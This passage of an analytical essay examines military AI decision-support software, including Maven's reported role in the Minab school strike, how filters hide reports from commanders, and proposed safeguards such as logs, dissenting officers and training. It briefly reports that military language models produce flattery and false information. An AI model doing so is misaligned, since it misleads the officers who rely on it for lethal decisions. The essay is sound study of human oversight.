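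The military experts he interviewed said reviewers normally look at a target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare images of the site in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. The software looks for changes only after a person becomes suspicious, but some staff apparently expected it to alert them to anything suspicious.

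Albergotti argues persuasively that the error began with people, who created the record and failed to correct it. His claim that software would have caught the error is untested. He also wrote in March, six months before officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Their account does not contradict his, because people can make an error and then trust software to find it. Neither account shows that an AI system independently chose to attack the school.

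### What the inquiries have established

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab school strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times describes an 18-page, non-binding report that classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes.

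The UN finding concerns a legal duty to verify targets, which applies regardless of the software a military uses. It strengthens the evidence that better checks were possible, but the published summaries do not establish what Maven displayed or how much staff relied on it.

The Pentagon inquiry could answer those questions, but the military has been slow to complete and release it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main report had been nearly complete for months.

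By mid-October, the Pentagon had still not published its report on the Minab school strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth intended to wait until after the US elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require it to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also called for the report's release.

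Until then, the claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven rests on anonymous officials' descriptions of an unpublished document. Some of these officials may have an interest in spreading the blame between software, schedules and staff cuts, and Palantir has a clear interest in denying fault. The evidence that the classification was outdated is stronger, because reporters have compared it with satellite images that anyone can buy.

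### Why neither case isolates ranking or display

In both cases, people acted on a short label instead of the evidence behind it, even after better information had become available. The label "F-14" lasted about four minutes, and "Revolutionary Guard facility" lasted about a decade. This supports the part of the structure claim about selection, but it doesn't show that arranging the same facts differently would have changed either decision.

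On the Vincennes, Rogers chose to concentrate on the gunboats and had his officers summarise the air picture; no ranking algorithm decided what he saw. At Minab, Maven may have ranked the site, but nobody has published its score or rank. With more than 1,000 targets to hit in a day, a lower rank might have delayed the strike by only a few hours.

In both cases, several things also went wrong at once. The Vincennes had a jammed gun, crowded voice circuits, recent warnings, an inexperienced officer at an important console and large screens that did not show altitude. Central Command had an old record, a compressed schedule, a smaller civilian-protection team and, by the officials' account, too much faith in its software. Removing any one of these factors might have prevented the deaths, but the others might still have been enough to cause them.

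Both cases are also known because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often crews read the same displays correctly, or how often targeting officers using Maven noticed that a building had become a school. The Navy's later trial of a decision-support screen was better evidence about displays because every team worked both with and without the new screen.

Investigators could do something similar with the target list for Iran. They could identify the sites whose records were out of date, count the errors that reviewers caught before the attack, and use Maven's logs to see what was on the screen each time. If reviewers caught a much larger share of the errors when the age of a record was visible, that would be evidence that the display affected their decisions. If they caught about the same share either way, the schedule or the staff cuts would be more likely explanations for the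 errors they missed.

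## What a commander needs in order to challenge the filtering

A reviewer looking at the Minab site would first have had to suspect that another record contradicted the label "Revolutionary Guard facility." The reviewer would then have had to find that record, or a recent image, before the attack began, and persuade someone to remove the site from the list. A commander with a filtered map faces similar obstacles. Researchers could test the opacity claim more easily by splitting it into separate conditions and checking which ones a headquarters fails to meet.

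### Five conditions

In the river brigade's case, the remark about the cracked pier scored 0.42, and the software shows only items above 0.50. To challenge that omission, the brigade needs most of the following:

1. **Knowledge.** Something tells the commander that the screen is incomplete, such as a note that the software is holding back reports about the northern bridge.
2. **Retrieval.** Somebody can find the patrol's remark and read it in the original words.
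3. **An independent source.** The brigade can learn about the pier without the software, for example by sending an engineer to look at it.
4. **Time.** The answer arrives before the reserve battalion has to move.
5. **Authority.** The officer who doubts the screen can delay the order, or can reach someone who will.

Being able to search the database can partly make up for lacking an independent source, and vice versa. For example, a search may be enough to find a patrol's remark about a crack in a bridge, but if the patrol never reported the crack, only a new inspection will reveal it. The commander also needs knowledge, time and authority, which have no such substitute.

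Suppose each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the brigade can use either retrieval or an independent source. A challenge would succeed about 49% of the time. If the chance that the commander knows something is missing falls to 10%, the success rate falls to about 6%, even with a perfect search function.

A commander does not need to understand how the model works to challenge its filtering. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that nobody can fully understand from systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice. A model may have too many connections for anyone to trace, or its developers may retrain it before a review is finished. Both kinds of opacity make errors harder to predict. But a commander can telephone the engineers without understanding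 the calculation, and understanding it does not ensure that there is an engineer to call.

### Why an omission is harder to question than bad advice

Wood and Rebera give an example in which security software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. Human review works well here, but it depends on the software having flagged the person. If the software had missed an armed man in the same crowd, the guard would have had no particular reason to review that part of the video.

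Staff can check bad advice because it contains a specific claim. If the brigade's screen reports tanks on the north road, one drone flight may be enough to show whether they are there. An omission is harder to check because the staff don't know where to start looking. The middle filter described earlier hides about 907 of 1,000 reports, and one officer reading them all at thirty seconds each would need more than seven and a half hours.

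People also learn less from omissions than from false reports. A drone may reach an empty road and show an officer that the report of tanks they accepted was false. But an officer who never saw the remark about the pier may blame the enemy, the weather or the driver when the bridge gives way, and trust the filter just as much the next day.

### The targeter and the hearing

In Katrina Manson's account, an artillery targeter found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why Maven had flagged each target. He had something to check, and presumably could have declined a target, but he had no reason to question one target rather than another.

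Accepting 20 suggestions in a row does not prove that a reviewer was careless. If 98% of the suggestions were correct, even a perfect reviewer would do so about two-thirds of the time. An examiner would have to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer rejected to tell good review from habit. GZERO Media's summary gives no error rate for the suggestions and doesn't mention whether anyone ran such a check. It reports that the US military knows its language models can produce flattery and false information, and does not yet have sufficient fixes.

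Witnesses raised the same problem at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes.

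Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that when software speeds up the whole process, it becomes difficult for outsiders to tell after a strike whether anyone exercised meaningful judgment. She added that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. A Pentagon inspector general's review from May supports part of this concern. It found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm, that funding for a data platform on such harm had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

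Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later, as well as how autonomous it is. He said a small change in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output. Officers therefore can't assume that a filter that showed yesterday's report of a cracked pier will show today's if today's patrol words it differently.

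The hearing is better evidence of what critics worry about than of how often those problems occur. The witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and the commission's witness list includes no serving commander, Pentagon official or software company. The commission also entered +972 Magazine's Lavender investigation into the record, so the hearing is not a fully independent source on that case.

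### Whether a human staff is easier to question

Defenders of the software can reply that human staffs also filter by unstated rules. The tired sergeant who sent the remark about the pier to the engineers was applying an unwritten rule, roughly that cracks are repair jobs, and he may not remember the remark an hour later. Software can at least record the remark, its score, the threshold and the time.

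With that record, an officer could run the last hour's reports through the filter again with the threshold at 0.40 and see what else appears. No human staff can offer this check, because the sergeant cannot repeat the last hour's work better rested.

To challenge the filtering, a commander needs software that has received the item, has kept it after rejecting it, and lets somebody find it in time. A mayor's telephone call never reaches the software if nobody types it in, and an archive that only the contractor can search does not let the commander's staff find the item in time. The software also has to record the settings and model version it used when it filtered the reports, because rerunning them through a newer model might show an item that the old one hid.

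Filtering is harder to challenge when a language model writes the summary, because an officer who wants to find what it left out has to read the full reports, which the summary was supposed to spare them. Data fusion creates a similar problem if it merges two tank companies into one symbol and discards the separate reports.

People have advantages as well. A commander can ask the sergeant, "Is there anything else about the northern bridge?" and, if the sergeant remembers, get an answer in ten seconds. The sergeant may also mention a doubt without being asked. A search for "northern bridge" is just as quick and doesn't depend on memory, but it could miss a remark if the patrol called the bridge "the old crossing".

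Whether a commander can more easily challenge filtering by software or by a staff depends on the particular software and staff. Software that keeps a searchable record of everything it hides can be easier to challenge than a staff that keeps none. Software without such a record has the same fault as a sergeant who filters reports by an unstated rule, but on a larger scale, because it applies its rule to every report on every shift.

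### Recommended safeguards and tested ones

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the debate over human control of military AI as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", meaning that people argue about what should happen more than they measure what actually happens. This is also true of the main proposals for decision-support software.

CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and a "responsible AI officer" in each unit who would spread knowledge and report mishaps. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. It also recommends that operators review every such target carefully at each stage. The ICRC asks for systems whose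 output users can understand, challenge, cross-check against another source and disregard.

These recommendations are based on argument and experience, and none comes with a trial of whether it works. Some of the experiments on displays and advice are relevant to similar measures, but they usually used a simpler task or a different kind of user.

| Safeguard | Condition it mainly serves | Nearest evidence |
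|---|---|---|
| Showing how much is hidden | Knowledge and retrieval | Experienced Navy users checked some of the aircraft that software had dimmed |
| Giving the age and origin of data | Knowledge | Officers valued a panel of evidence and assumptions when they had time to read it |
| A first judgment before advice | An independent source | Luggage screeners received advice before or after inspecting a bag |
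| A dissenting officer | Authority | Patriot officers in pairs still showed order effects |
| Logs | Retrieval, mostly after the event | The tapes of the USS Vincennes corrected the crew's account |
| Training | Knowledge | West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public |

None of the six gives a commander more time, and several take time. The ICRC therefore treats time as a separate requirement and notes that "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Software could help to offset that delay. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC cites a study in which a planning tool cut one process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. A headquarters that spent one of the saved hours on checking would still finish more than 14 hours sooner.

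### Showing what the filter hides

The simplest version of this safeguard is a line at the bottom of the screen, such as "907 reports hidden". Officers will soon stop reading it, because the number will be large every hour. A count by subject would help more. If the line read "100 hidden reports mention a bridge", a commander choosing between two bridges would know which hidden reports to check.

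Suppose an officer has twenty minutes to look for the five important reports that the middle filter hides. At thirty seconds per report, the officer can open 40. If the officer picks them at random from all 907, the chance of finding at least one important report is about 20%. If all five important reports mention a bridge and the software can list the 100 hidden reports that do, picking the 40 at random from that list raises the chance to about 93%.

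The Navy decluttering experiment gives this idea some indirect support, because its users checked some of the dimmed aircraft. But they could see where every dimmed symbol was on the map, while someone given a count learns only that hidden items exist. An experiment could place the remark about the pier below the threshold, divide staffs into three groups that see no count, a total, or a count for each bridge, and measure how many find the remark before the deadline.

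A count covers only what reached the software. A count of zero for the southern bridge could mean that there was nothing to report or that no patrol had gone there.

### Giving the age and origin of data

Knowing the time of the last search would help the commander tell those two cases apart. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 20% chance that enemy engineers are at the southern bridge. If drones have searched the whole bank, the software has a 90% chance of flagging the engineers if they are there, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if nobody is. If no warning appears, the chance that the engineers are there drops to about 3%. If the drones have searched only half the bank, the software has only a 45% chance of flagging the engineers, and the lack of a warning lowers the chance that they are there only to about 13%.

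A commander needs a line such as "southern bank: half searched, last pass 06:10" to tell which figure is closer to the truth, because both situations look identical without it.

Dates can also mislead if a database stamps a record whenever someone copies it, because a ten-year-old observation may then carry yesterday's date. The display should show when a person or sensor last observed the place. If an item has passed through several headquarters, the display should also show its original source, as it should for copied reports.

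In the Navy's TADMUS trial, officers valued the panel of evidence and assumptions but turned more often to quicker displays. This is the best evidence that officers would use such information. At West Point, cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, which suggests that trained people do notice labels about reliability. Neither experiment isolated the effect of the date on a record. A date beside the symbol takes a second to read, so commanders may be more likely to read it than a panel when time is short, but this is an untested guess.

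### Judging before the advice appears

If an officer writes down a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation, any difference between the two is visible. This makes the officer a partly independent source, but it protects only partly against the filtering if the officer formed the judgment from the same filtered map.

Everyone in the West Point and face-matching experiments had to give a first answer, so the results can't show what difference that answer made. Rieger and Manzey varied when the advice arrived, and a shorter deadline did not hurt the performance of luggage screeners who received the software's advice after inspecting the bag. This is a reason to try late advice in a headquarters, although assessing a river crossing takes much longer than inspecting a bag.

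A commander who has written down a first judgment, such as "defend the north", may then resist good advice as well as bad. The Army intelligence analysts in Tolcott's study favoured reports that supported the answer they had already given. People in the face-matching experiment also answered first, and they did worse with the system's help than the system did alone.

A commander at the river also cannot judge from raw data, because nobody can read 1,200 items in twenty minutes. Before opening the ranked list, the commander could write down questions instead of an answer, choosing those that could change the decision, such as whether each bridge can carry a tank. If the list doesn't include the northern bridge's strength, the commander would see that this question is still unanswered. Existing lists of critical information requirements partly serve this purpose, but the commander would have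 to compare them with the screen each time.

### Assigning a dissenting officer

Junior officers may see a problem and say nothing, especially when everyone else is working at the software's pace. If the commander appoints one officer to argue against the displayed picture, that officer can object as part of the job, without needing unusual courage.

A second person reading the same screen adds little protection against an omission, because neither person sees the missing fact. In the Patriot research, order effects appeared in two-person teams as well as in individuals, which is another reason for caution about relying on a second reader. Those teams had no appointed dissenter, so the research did not test that safeguard.

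The officer on the Vincennes who called out that the aircraft might be an airliner had no new evidence and no power to delay the decision. A dissenter would have a better chance of changing a decision with access to the reports the software hid, a telephone line to the patrols, and the right to delay an order for a fixed time when the enemy's movements allow it.

The dissenter could also lose influence over time. If the dissenter objects to all 50 decisions in an exercise and two of them are wrong, 96% of the objections will be groundless, and the commander will probably have stopped listening before the second mistake. Requiring the dissenter to name a specific missing fact, such as the condition of a pier, would reduce the number of objections and make each one easier to check.

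CSET's responsible AI officer mainly teaches and reports, rather than dissents. Naming one accountable person, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways' memo proposes, settles who answers for an attack. But that person isn't a dissenter either, and may have no more information than the targeter who clicked "accept". The memo also proposes a careful review of every target that AI generates, but reviewers have limited time, and the review would leave out the reports that the software rejected.

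### Keeping logs

Logs rarely help a commander in the middle of a decision, but investigators and developers can use them to find errors that nobody noticed at the time. Investigators used the Vincennes tapes to find such an error about the airliner's altitude, but they could not recover what the captain and his closest advisers had selected on their consoles. A useful log for command software would therefore record what each officer's screen showed as well as what the database contained.

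A useful log would also record the reports that the software rejected. An entry such as "Major A approved target 12 at 09:14" shows who approved the target, but not that a contrary report fell below the software's threshold. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs and readable traces of a model's reasoning. They ask that these traces be faithful, meaning that they match how the model reached its output, which is a demanding condition for a language model.

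Somebody then has to read the logs. CSET recommends that units document software flaws and users' mistakes the way the armed services already report accidents. The Pentagon's civilian-harm platform lost its funding, which shows how easily this step can lapse even where the policy exists.

The German defence company Helsing has launched Clarity, a rival to Maven. According to *Helsing lancia Clarity*, an article in Italy's Key4biz, hundreds of AI agents examine data from sensors, satellites, written reports and other sources in parallel, then present possible threats to an operator. As part of its sales pitch, Helsing says the operator must examine the evidence and authorise every step towards using a weapon, and that the software records each decision with the name of the person responsible.

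Helsing also says that Clarity treats something as a threat only when independent sources agree and confidence is high. If it works as described, this rule would reduce false alarms but increase missed threats. Suppose two independent sources each detect a real tank company 80% of the time and each raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 1% but raises the share of real companies missed from 20% to 36%. If the second source is actually a copy of the first, false alarms stay at 10%.

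These are still Helsing's own claims about its design. At launch, the company named no customers and published no independent tests or accuracy figures. Key4biz adds that under pressure, an operator's review can become a quick confirmation of the machine's output. Logging the operator's name would record that confirmation but not prevent it.

### Training

Almost everyone who writes about these systems recommends training. CSET and IAPS say operators should learn the software's limits, and IAPS says commanders and technical staff should too. At the hearing, Chapa called for special courses for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

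The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. The West Point cadets did better than the public, but not necessarily because of their training. In the 1993 experiment, training about the task did not remove the order effect.

Wood and Rebera argue for a different kind of training, aimed at practical judgment more than technical knowledge. They compare a skilled operator with an animal handler, who can't read an animal's mind but learns from small cues what it is likely to do. Soldiers already train to assess situations quickly, so they could learn to assess software as well. The argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it does answer the objection that no commander will ever understand a neural network, since many people work safely with dogs without understanding their brains.

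The comparison is less convincing for a filter, because a handler sees what the dog does and corrects it, while an officer usually sees nothing when a filter hides a report. Months of daily use could therefore teach the officer a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about omissions. Trainers could supply the missing feedback by planting important reports below the filter's threshold during exercises and revealing them afterwards. If officers in those exercises later found more planted reports than colleagues who had only attended lectures, this would be direct evidence that training helps.

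Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They advise commanders to avoid opaque systems by default, but to use them when they would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions that matter. A commander who follows this advice will start to rely on the filter when least able to question it. Wood and Rebera partly address this problem by recommending limits on where, when and how cautiously a system operates. A brigade could agree on those limits while it is rested. For example, it could decide that the software may never hide a report about a bridge's condition.

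### What the rules require

The best-known US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. According to Military Times, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want the Pentagon to expand it.

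It is unclear whether the requirement still applies even to weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to Congress in June, still cites the requirement's wording as Pentagon policy, and Military Times described the requirement as current in September. The letter adds that federal law does not clearly forbid AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control.

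*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in a law journal, concerns a declaration that has a wider scope than the first document but less force. The declaration covers military AI and autonomy in general, which would include software that only informs a decision. States that endorse it undertake, among other things, to train personnel in the limits of such systems and to reduce automation bias, but these commitments are political and not legally binding.

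The duty to take precautions in attack applies more broadly, because international humanitarian law places it on people whatever tools they use. According to the ICRC, those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm and must assess the information available from all sources. The ICRC considers that relying on a single decision-support system's output to judge whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy that duty. This is a legal argument for an independent source, the third of the five conditions.

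The law does not specify how the duty applies to a report that a filter has hidden. Suppose a commander shells a building near the river. A patrol had noted that families were sheltering there, but the note scored 0.42, below the threshold for display. The commander could argue that nobody could have found the note among 907 others in twenty minutes. An investigator might answer that the note was in the brigade's own database, and that the headquarters had chosen both the threshold and a screen that showed nothing about the reports below it.
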